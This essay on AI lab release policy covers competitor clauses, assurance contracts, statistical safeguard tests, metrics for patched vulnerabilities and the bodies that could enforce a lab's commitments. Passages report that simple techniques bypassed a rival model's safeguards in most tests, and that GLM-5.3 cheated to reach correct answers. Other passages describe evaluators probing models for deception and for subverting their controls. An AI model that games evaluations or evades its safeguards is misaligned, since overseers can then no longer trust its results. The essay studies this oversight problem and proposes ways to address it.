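The opposite assumption is that anyone who can beat A's safeguards can also beat B's. In that case 10% of attackers get through whether A is at 95% or 91%, and A's change does no harm. The truth is probably somewhere in between. To find out, someone would have to test both models with the same attackers, since A can't learn this by testing only its own safeguards.

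Small marginal risks add up across labs. A third lab compares its release with a world that the first two have already made more dangerous.

### Why a lab might use its clause too early

A lab that wants to release a model has an incentive to believe that its rivals are careless, and the evidence will seldom clearly contradict that belief. Even the AI Security Institute's tests of Fable 5 did not show how the model's safeguards compared with those of other models. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than any rival it cites, but there is no agreed way to measure whether it has.

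The pressure is also greatest in the first days after a rival's launch, when the evidence is weakest. Customers may be leaving and executives may want to respond, but outside testers have barely started. A jailbreak posted that week might reflect a serious weakness or a fault that the rival will fix within days. The lab can call its conclusion "rigorous" either way, because the word has no fixed meaning in the policy.

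Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause the day after the company published it. The objection also applies to honest labs, since neither lab in the two-lab example lied and each kept its promise as it understood it.

### Has any lab used its clause?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have formally invoked a competitor clause by early December 2026. OpenAI would have had to publicly acknowledge doing so, and it argued when releasing GPT-6 Astra that its own safeguards were sufficient, not that a rival's were worse. The clause was still available to OpenAI, which wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The rewrite of the framework that OpenAI began in August may change the wording.

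Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Its first two scenarios became more relevant on November 10, when it announced that it had met the threshold for automating AI research. It is unclear whether they applied, because the definition of "highly capable" concerns a particular model, while Anthropic based its announcement on its overall rate of progress.

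Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models later that month. It probably wasn't acting under the first scenario, because OpenAI was too close behind for Anthropic to have clear evidence of a lead. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic may also pause in cases the scenarios don't cover. The pause suggests that a lab with a close rival can still hold back, but Anthropic had not promised to do so.

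Labs can also use the reasoning behind these clauses informally. In June Anthropic compared the risks of Fable 5, with its safeguards, to those of models already in use across the industry. A lab can make that comparison in a launch announcement without going through any of the checks in its policy.

### Promises that start when others join

An assurance contract is a promise that takes effect only if enough other people make it too. Crowdfunding works this way when backers pay only if a project reaches its target. Each AI lab could promise to withhold models that fail an agreed safeguard test, provided that certain rivals promise the same.

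The benefit is clear from the earlier two-lab example, in which each lab gets 3 if both withhold a model, 1 if both release and 4 if it releases alone, so that releasing always pays better. Now suppose they can sign an enforceable contract that binds them only if both sign, and let *q* be the probability that the other lab signs. A lab that signs can expect

3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

A lab that refuses to sign gets 1, because the contract never takes effect and both labs release. So signing is better if there is any chance the other lab will sign. The contract removes the danger of being the only careful lab, which was the main reason not to promise anything.

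Once the contract is in force, a lab is still tempted to cheat, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if it secretly breaks the contract. To deter this, the expected penalty must be at least 1, so if outsiders would catch only half of all breaches, the penalty for a proven one must be at least 2.

The labs also have to decide how many of them must sign for the contract to take effect. If five labs each have an independent 90% chance of signing, the chance that all five do is 59%. Requiring only four raises the chance to 92%, but the fifth lab, which is likely to be the least careful, may then stay out and keep releasing models.

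OpenAI's clause allows a strict promise already in force to weaken when one rival behaves badly. An assurance contract instead adds a promise that takes effect only when rivals agree to behave well, so one careless lab can stop the new promise from starting but can't weaken the other labs' existing rules. A lab could keep a fixed minimum standard whatever happens and use an assurance contract to commit to a stricter one once named rivals do too.

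Anthropic's second scenario resembles an assurance contract, since it also makes the company do more when others are careful. But the scenario depends on what competitors have already achieved, not on what they promise. If every lab had the same clause and weak safeguards, none would have to improve first, whereas the promises in an assurance contract all take effect together.

In September 2026 the leading labs began talking about joint arrangements. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported Altman's suggestion that a coordinated plan might be coming. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that work on safety steps was under way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also discussing a body to set industry standards, according to 李's Chinese news report, *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*. Altman told staff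 that the labs should go ahead even without the US government, but that worldwide coordination would need governments.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, but left out most of what a contract would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say who would check that labs obeyed the limits or what would happen if one didn't.

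They did suggest a common measure, perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It could help determine when a limit applies, but it measures ability, not safeguards. Publishing the scores would also show labs how close their rivals are. In the race model described earlier, that knowledge makes labs less careful unless something binds them.

### Verification and antitrust law

A model's release is public, but somebody has to test whether its safeguards meet the agreed standard. For a fair comparison, testers of similar skill would need the same amount of time with each lab's model. In September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting to support collective action. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, as listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), include audits and evaluators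 who work inside the labs with employee-like access. One organisation with staff inside several labs could compare their safeguards without passing any lab's secrets to another.

Antitrust law may be a larger obstacle. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and two labs that agree to keep their best models off the market are restricting supply. A safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected public safety.

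This suspicion is reasonable. Labs that jointly withheld their newest models could keep prices high on the ones they still sold, and could write a safety standard that smaller companies can't afford to meet. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that critics see the two companies' proposals partly as an attempt to entrench themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits but also acknowledged that competition "drives progress, gives people choice" and helps prevent a concentration of power.

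Labs face less antitrust risk when they cooperate on test methods or warn each other about attacks than when they agree to delay releases. In July 2026 Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI labs that share information about threats, according to Mills. Such an exemption would not cover an agreement to delay releases.

A lab that sets its own minimum standard without consulting anyone has made no agreement, so it runs little antitrust risk. A public promise that takes effect only if named competitors join is riskier, because the lab is inviting them to agree. Legislation would avoid the problem, since labs that obey the same law have not conspired. It could also impose the stricter standard on all of them on the same day, but only in the countries that passed it.

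## What should a release condition say?

A lab can write a release condition on its own when it decides to withhold a model, without knowing what its rivals will do. The condition should state the harm the lab wants to prevent, the test its safeguards must pass and how well protected defenders must be. It should also set a notice period and a review date, name the people who decide, say how the lab will respond to a rival's release, limit later changes to the condition and list the events that would make the lab withdraw the model.

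If-then commitments, which Anthropic used in its first safety policy, already contain part of a release condition. In the main example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the commitment requires that a determined person would reliably fail to get this help from the deployed model and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights.

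A lab that withholds a model already believes that the "if" in an if-then commitment is true, so the release condition spells out the "then" in detail. Requiring that attempts to misuse the model "reliably fail" is a reasonable aim, but the lab still has to specify who tries, for how long, and how many successes are too many.

### The harm and the safeguard test

The Carnegie example specifies an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the threshold if it gives that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. A release condition needs similar detail, because safeguards that stop an amateur may not stop a professional team.

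A release condition also needs a fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's framework, so that a rival's careless release doesn't make the condition easier to meet. The lab could use the tools that were public on the day it withheld the model.

Suppose outside testers check the safeguards by trying to get the model to complete 300 harmful hacking tasks, spending an hour on each. The safeguards pass if the testers succeed on no more than two. If the tasks are independent, safeguards that let through 0.3% of such attempts would pass 94% of the time. Safeguards that let through 1% would pass 42% of the time, and safeguards that let through 3% would pass 0.6% of the time.

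A lab could exploit that 42% chance by taking the test repeatedly. With three attempts and no real improvement, the 1% safeguards would have an 81% chance of passing at least once. Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a drug trial's results before it ends. If the drug has no effect, one test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect, but five evenly spaced checks raise that chance to about 14%. Trial protocols therefore set stopping rules in advance. Under a rule by the statistician Stuart Pocock, each of the five checks uses a level of about 1.6%, which brings the overall chance back to 5%.

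The lab can borrow this idea by making retests harder. If safeguards pass a retest only when testers fail on all 300 tasks, safeguards that testers can defeat on 1% of tasks have a 48% chance of passing within three attempts, instead of 81%. The testers should also use new tasks each time and publish every result, including failures.

A single trick might unlock all 300 tasks, so the testers should also spend a stated time, such as 1,000 hours, searching for universal jailbreaks. They should attack the version customers will get, which most testers did not do before the launch of Fable 5. The condition should name the tester, and a substitute in case the first declines. Otherwise the lab could choose a weaker team once it knows how its safeguards perform.

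### Counting repaired flaws

An obvious condition for releasing a hacking model is that software makers have fixed most of the flaws it found. Judging by Anthropic's record, a lab could wait indefinitely for this.

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, many without outside review, to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and these maintainers had released fixes for 629. On May 22, the dashboard had listed 1,596 reported and 97 fixed, according to a mailing-list post hosted by Openwall (2026).

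In those 164 days, the share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a fix nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws while maintainers fixed 532 more, or about 15 for every 100 new reports. If both continued at that pace, the fixed share would level off at about 15% and never reach half. Even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws, maintainers working at the same pace would need another 19 months to fix half of those already reported.

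Part of the backlog is so new that maintainers have hardly had time to read it, but they have been slow with older reports too. More than five months after May 22, they had fixed at most 39% of the flaws reported by that date, and that figure assumes all 629 fixes were for those flaws.

The result also depends on how hard a lab searches for flaws. Searching hard adds to the total and delays the lab's release, so a lab can get closer to meeting the condition by ending its search, without making anyone safer.

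### Which count?

People also disagree about how many flaws maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, puts the number at 217 in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls the result "a staggering failure". It took the figure from the detailed ledger behind Anthropic's dashboard. The German site KIberblick compared the two sources in *Glasswing* (2026) and found that the ledger marks 217 of the 629 flaws as fixed. The dashboard counts any flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report.

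The choice of source affects the trend even more. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger listed 202 fixes in early September and the dashboard 421. By November 2, the ledger's count had risen by 15 and the dashboard's by 208. A lab whose release condition mentioned only "fixed" flaws, without naming a source, could cite whichever figure suited it.

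Neither figure includes the repairs that Anthropic's partners made to their own products, and there could be many of these. Anthropic wrote in an early update on Project Glasswing that the latest Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

The lab must also decide which flaws are serious. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. VulnCheck has attributed 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers have exploited. Fixing most of these flaws may therefore do little to prevent attacks, although attackers with a Mythos-class model might exploit more of them.

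Releasing a fix protects only those who install it and can put everyone else in more danger. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) writes for Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, that attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. If a release condition measured only whether patches had been released, it would count a hospital that hadn't installed one as protected just as its risk rose.

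### A measure that can come true

A workable measure uses a fixed list of flaws. The lab names, say, 100 widely used products on the day it withholds the model and searches them for 30 days with a stated budget. An outside firm then confirms which flaws are serious and exploitable. Later discoveries still go to the maintainers, but they don't count towards the condition. Protection is then

share of listed flaws with a fix × share of affected machines that have installed it

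If the list has 400 flaws, maintainers have fixed 340 (85%), and 75% of machines have the fixes, protection is 0.85 × 0.75, or about 64%. This assumes people install all the fixes at about the same rate. Turning off a vulnerable feature should count as a fix if the outside firm confirms it works.

This gives the lab a better incentive. It can release sooner by paying engineers to write and test patches, and it gains nothing by searching less once the list is set. It would probably have to pay, because at the pace of Anthropic's early open-source reports, protection would still be below 40% after five months, even if everyone installed every fix.

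Some software will remain unfixed for years, so the measure also needs an end date. Project Zero often argued with companies about whether they had really fixed a flaw. Since November, it has published each flaw a set number of days after reporting it, regardless of whether the company has fixed it. Similarly, a withheld model could have a date after which the lab no longer has to wait for defenders, though it must still pass the safeguard test. A known date also gives software makers a reason to fix flaws sooner.

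The date shouldn't be too early. Companies warned Project Zero that they might stop trying if they couldn't meet a deadline. Project Zero is therefore cutting its deadline in stages, from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, and it announced both dates in advance.

The list doesn't show how many flaws the model could still find. Before release, the tester should therefore run the model against current versions of the same 100 products, with the original budget, and publish how many it can still break into. That number would show whether waiting had helped, but it would make a poor pass mark because nobody knows how fast it would fall.

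### Notice, decisions and changes

A notice period gives outsiders time to read the test results and object before customers depend on the model. Thirty days would be enough for another tester to check the main findings, and defenders could prepare for the launch. The notice should include a safety case that connects the test results to the harm. For instance, it would have to explain why an attacker couldn't avoid detection by splitting a task among fifty accounts, a tactic the 300-task test might not cover.

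The people who approve the release should include some who don't profit from it. Saunders treats this as a minimum in *Principles for the AGI Race*, because even people who have worked hard to make a system safe may be unable to think critically about its dangers. Drug trials often have an independent committee that sees the interim results while the company running the trial does not. A lab's committee should have the power to block a release that meets every written term, but not to waive a term. If it could waive terms, executives would have a reason to press it to do so.

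A veto could keep a useful model off the market forever, so it should expire after 90 days unless the committee publishes a new reason based on harm. The lab should also review the whole condition every 90 days and publish its progress on each term. OpenAI has restricted voice cloning since 2024 without having to review the restriction or publish its progress.

The lab may tighten its terms for the withheld model at any time, but any loosening should apply only to models that it finishes training later. Anthropic already treats software flaws this way. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before it publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, but only for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. A lab can still miss a written deadline. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that it had left some serious flaws unpublished past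 its own 90-day limit, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that developers should act as if they had made their commitments several years ago, before they got used to more capable models. That would counter the tendency for standards to slip a little with each release. But nobody can prove what a lab would have promised in 2020, so it is easier to hold a lab to a dated, written commitment.

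The condition also needs to cover what happens after release. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". A lab could publish those conditions as triggers for withdrawal. Withdrawing a model should require weaker evidence than releasing it, much as drug trials often stop sooner for signs of harm than for signs of benefit. A lab can also withdraw a model for only some uses, as with Fable 5, by sending hacking requests to a weaker model.

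### When is a rival's model equal?

A lab should loosen its release condition in response to a rival's model only if attackers can use that model in place of the lab's. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking ability. At first only trusted partners could use it, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), but the weights were public by early September. That was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and only three months after Anthropic predicted that many developers would have such models in six to twelve months.

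In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report using simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed the model.

A lab could reasonably call a rival's model equal to its own when the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates is above 75%. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports 50 successes in 410 exploit-writing attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 successes for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 succeeded 89% as often, but the interval runs from about 63% to 127%, so a test of that size can't show whether the models are equal. With the same success rates in 2,000 attempts each, the interval would be 76%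 to 105%, which would meet the threshold.

Testers must also read the record of what the model did. The testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had cheated to get some of its correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). If a rival model's score includes answers it got by cheating, the lab could loosen its condition because of an ability that attackers don't have.

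### Terms for an invented model

Suppose a lab finishes a model called Kestrel that can break into well-defended systems. On day 0 it withholds the model and publishes these terms. The numbers are illustrative, and a real lab would need to adjust them to its model.

| Term | What the lab promises |
|---|---|
| Harm | The public version won't enable a team with $50,000 and six months to break into an essential service, if the tools public on day 0 couldn't |
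| Models covered | Kestrel, anything built from it, and any other model of the lab's that does at least 75% as well at writing exploits |
| Safeguards | A named government institute succeeds on at most 2 of 300 attack tasks (none in a retest) and finds no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours |
| Defenders | Protection reaches 60% for the flaws Kestrel finds in 100 named products by day 30; this term lapses on day 240 |
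| Notice | 30 days between publishing the results and release |
| Decision | The chief executive proposes release; a committee of five, three of them with no financial stake, can veto it |
| Equal open-weight model | Once the institute confirms it, the defenders term lapses, the pass mark becomes 15 of 300 tasks and notice falls to 7 days |
| Equal hosted model | Nothing changes, unless the institute can still get more than half the tasks past its safeguards after 60 days; then the lab treats it as open-weight |
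| Amendments | Looser terms apply only to models that finish training later |
| Review | The lab publishes its progress on every term each 90 days |
| Withdrawal | Within 24 hours of a public universal jailbreak or a serious attack traced to Kestrel, a weaker model takes over hacking requests until Kestrel passes a new test |

The lab can sell trusted access throughout, because the terms govern only general availability. The terms don't allow the lab to publish Kestrel's weights, since it could never withdraw them.

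By day 100, Kestrel has failed one safeguard test because the institute succeeded on 5 of the 300 tasks, although it found no universal jailbreak. Maintainers have fixed 55% of the listed flaws and 70% of machines have the fixes, so protection is about 39%.

### A rival launches with weaker safeguards

On day 100, a rival opens an equally capable model to the public on its own servers. The institute tries the same kinds of task on it and succeeds on 60 of 300, or 20%. That is much worse than Kestrel's result but well under half, so the lab's terms do not change. The lab must still improve the safeguards, pass a retest, wait for protection to reach 60% and give 30 days' notice. If the retest takes until day 140 and protection reaches 60% on day 170, the earliest release date is day 200.

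The lab will lose customers in those 100 days, and its sales staff will point out that attackers can already use the rival's product. But the rival can fix its safeguards for every user at once, so attackers may not keep that access. If the lab instead matched the rival's 20% and the two sets of safeguards failed independently, an attacker who tried both models would succeed on 36% of tasks (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If Kestrel let through 1%, the figure would be about 21%.

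### An equal open-weight model appears

If the new model is open-weight, the lab must ask the institute to compare it with Kestrel. Suppose the institute finishes on day 114 and finds that the new model does 89% as well as Kestrel, with a confidence interval of 76% to 105%. The lab no longer has to wait for defenders, and the pass mark for its safeguards becomes 15 of 300, so Kestrel's earlier result of 5 is now good enough. If the committee agrees, the lab can release Kestrel on day 121, after a week's notice.

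This release would come much earlier than day 200, but it would still be principled, because the lab wrote the exception before it knew which rival would benefit, and an outside tester confirmed that the facts about harm had changed. The exception in the Carnegie example is looser, because it would let a developer stop complying when a less careful rival is merely close to building a more capable model.

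The terms still require safeguards on Kestrel because an open-weight model isn't a perfect substitute for it. Attackers need suitable hardware and some skill to run an open-weight model, while anyone with a credit card could use Kestrel. Attackers may also take time to start using the open model. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on October 6 that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. This is weak evidence that such models are safe, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, but it is a reason not to assume that every attacker has an open model as soon as its weights are released.

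### Revenue falls short

Suppose instead that on day 100 the lab finds its revenue is 40% below plan. None of the terms mention revenue, so the shortfall doesn't change what the lab has to do. It also can't sell a slightly retrained Kestrel under another name, because the condition covers anything built from the model.

The lab can sell more trusted access. If 300 vetted organisations each paid $2 million a year, it would earn $600 million while the public waited. It could also sell a less capable model or borrow against Kestrel's expected sales. If none of that is enough and the company fails, its creditors might sell the weights to someone less careful. The lab should therefore arrange by contract for any buyer to take on the same terms, because a policy on its website can't bind a buyer.

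### Objections to precise terms

Precise tests can go out of date. Even the Carnegie piece predicts that many current tests will look ill-conceived within a year or two. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, favours releasing imperfect risk policies early and improving them through use. That is good advice for a company's general policy, which has to cover models nobody has built, but a condition for one finished model needs to last only months. It can also specify the testers' skill, their hours and the pass mark while letting them choose whichever attacks work at the time.

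Sometimes a test will still turn out to be faulty. The institute, but not the lab, should then be able to replace it with one that the institute certifies as at least as hard. The drawback is that a lab will occasionally be stuck with a poor test for several months, but Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds suggests that a lab free to revise a difficult requirement will usually find reasons to do so.

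Labs may also train their classifiers to block the 300 test tasks and little else, if their engineers know what those tasks are. Using new tasks for every attempt largely prevents this. A lab that knows only the general kinds of task can still train for them, but if its safeguards then stop attacks its engineers haven't seen, the safeguards have improved.

If the tasks are secret, outsiders also can't tell whether the tester made them easier after the lab failed. Anthropic's flaw ledger has a technique for this. Before Anthropic can safely describe a flaw, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. When the description comes out, anyone can recompute the code and see whether the text has changed. An institute could publish a hash of its tasks and scoring rules on day 0 and reveal the tasks once Kestrel had passed. It should add random characters to the file before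 hashing it so that nobody can work out short entries by guessing.

Publishing the conditions need not help attackers much. An attacker learns little from knowing that the pass mark is 2 in 300 or that testers will spend 1,000 hours. The tasks, successful jailbreaks and unrepaired flaws would be useful, but the lab can keep them sealed. Attackers do learn from the notice period when to expect the model, but so do defenders.

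Delay is a harder objection to answer, because withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it well. Trusted access reduces this problem. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its programmes for security workers into three access tiers in October. But vetting takes time, and small organisations are the least likely to apply. Ordinary customers also lose the model's help with work unrelated to hacking.

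The value of waiting also falls over time. Suppose each month of delay costs users and defenders $50 million in lost benefits. In the first months, each month of repairs lowers the chance of a $5 billion attack by two percentage points, which is worth $100 million, so the lab should wait. By the eighth month, the remaining flaws are in software that hardly anyone updates, and another month lowers the chance by only half a point, which is worth $25 million. Waiting for defenders now costs more than it saves, so that term lapses on day 240. The safeguard test has no such date, because even in the eighth month, releasing Kestrel with safeguards that don't work is as dangerous as releasing it with none.

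## Who can hold a lab to its conditions?

Conditions like Kestrel's bind a lab only if somebody enforces them. A good enforcer can see when the lab breaks a condition, can stop the release, and would lose something by failing to act. Nobody inside or outside Anthropic or OpenAI clearly meets all three requirements.

### Executives and boards

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer see the test results and make the final decision, but they are also best placed to excuse a breach. Under Anthropic's current policy, the officer interprets the rules, approves releases, receives complaints about violations, and works with the chief executive to propose rule changes. If a model failed to meet its release condition, the two could propose a looser one the same day.

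The board would have to approve that change, and it can dismiss the chief executive. But the policy normally requires executives to send the board a Risk Report only after they have approved the report themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI are also both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting that balance, which excludes outsiders such as a hospital worried about a model's hacking abilities.

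A board's strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, may also fail. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and can demand information from management, so it could see a breach and act on it.

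The committee's weak point is the foundation's financial interest in the outcome. The foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI after the restructuring, so a long delay to an important model would reduce the foundation's wealth. The committee also has less control over the rules than over individual releases. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff will present important changes in that document to the committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's approval.

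### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect a majority of its board. Since version 3.2 of the policy, the trust can order an outside review of any Risk Report, with reviewers whom Anthropic selects and the trust approves. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. The trust can declare that the public version of a report omits too much for an outside researcher to judge the risk. If that report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic must then complete a full external review.

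These powers help the trust discover a breach but don't let it veto a release. Its closest power to a veto is refusing to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic must consult the trust about policy changes but doesn't need its consent. The trust could replace directors, but that would be a drastic response to a dispute over one launch, and probably too slow.

Trustees have the best incentives of anyone inside the company to enforce release conditions, because a delay doesn't reduce their wealth. However, Anthropic disclosed in its 2023 description of the trust that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement. Shareholders, who have the most to gain from a release, could therefore weaken the body meant to restrain them, although they would have to act openly enough to assemble that majority.

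### Employees

Employees may notice a breach before any director does. Anthropic promises to show each complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it promised to show the reports to everyone with regular clearance, but it narrowed the group because some of the material was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Other regular staff now get a version with minimal redactions.

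An Anthropic employee who suspects a breach can report it anonymously to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic must investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. When it confirms a breach that involves a serious safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it can decide whether to tell the public. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally about possible violations, which could catch some problems before anyone makes a formal accusation.

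California law protects employees who work on severe risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the state's AI law. Engineers in other jobs have to rely on general whistleblower law.

No single employee can stop a release, and many employees own shares that would lose value if the company fell behind. Employees have much more power when they act together, but OpenAI's staff used that power in 2023 to bring back a chief executive whom the board had tried to remove.

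### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab while employed by an outside organisation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. It also set conditions for evaluators' independence, including that they hold no equity in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

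METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories of sensitive information that it defined in advance, but it also decides what falls into each category. It therefore has some control over which evidence is published, even when it can't change METR's conclusions.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they can use legal powers if it ignores them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff.

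Anthropic's policy deals with part of this objection. It bars people from formally reviewing the company's Risk Reports if they have a financial interest in Anthropic or a relative, partner or housemate there. The rule also covers reviewers' superiors. It doesn't cover ordinary friendships, which may matter in a small field where people often move between labs and evaluators. Even a completely independent evaluator would have no power to stop a release.

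OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for its embedded assessment programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, sets up separate protocols for the scope of the work, disputes and publication. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assignments are short and specific. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Both could improve the evidence behind a release decision,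 but neither team is asked to decide whether OpenAI has met a release condition. A four-month assignment could also end while OpenAI is still withholding a model.

Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI denies Apollo access to an important system, readers can at least learn that Apollo's favourable results don't cover it.

On September 12, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot seemed much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept the pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,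 in which companies agreed to work with independent evaluators. It may expand the programme later. For now, a public promise about enforcement has gone partly unfulfilled for nearly three months, and the only penalty has been criticism.

### What METR could publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can learn with different amounts of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* before the employee-like arrangement began, working only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

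Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

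An assurance based on limited ability becomes less useful with every new model. Yet the review didn't oblige Anthropic to do anything, and 20 days later the company released Claude Mythos 5.2. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February report, was even less favourable, finding that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's evaluators had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

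METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it couldn't publish much of what it learned. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

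The access still revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. In August the company reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement wasn't false, because Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and the company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

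Redactions would do less damage if the lab had written a precise release condition. METR had to interpret ambiguous evidence about the pace of research, so readers who couldn't see the evidence had to trust its judgment. If a condition allowed testers at most two successes in 300 attempts, an evaluator could publish the number of successes without revealing trade secrets.

Formal reviews can also come months after a release. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and each may exclude anything that happened in the 30 days before publication. A model released just after one report's cut-off date might not appear in a full report for about seven months. Anthropic must publish its own analysis sooner if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, but it can release the model before an outsider has checked that analysis.

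### Three sets of legal rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish a safety framework. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

| Rules | Do they make a published policy enforceable? | Can the lab still amend it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
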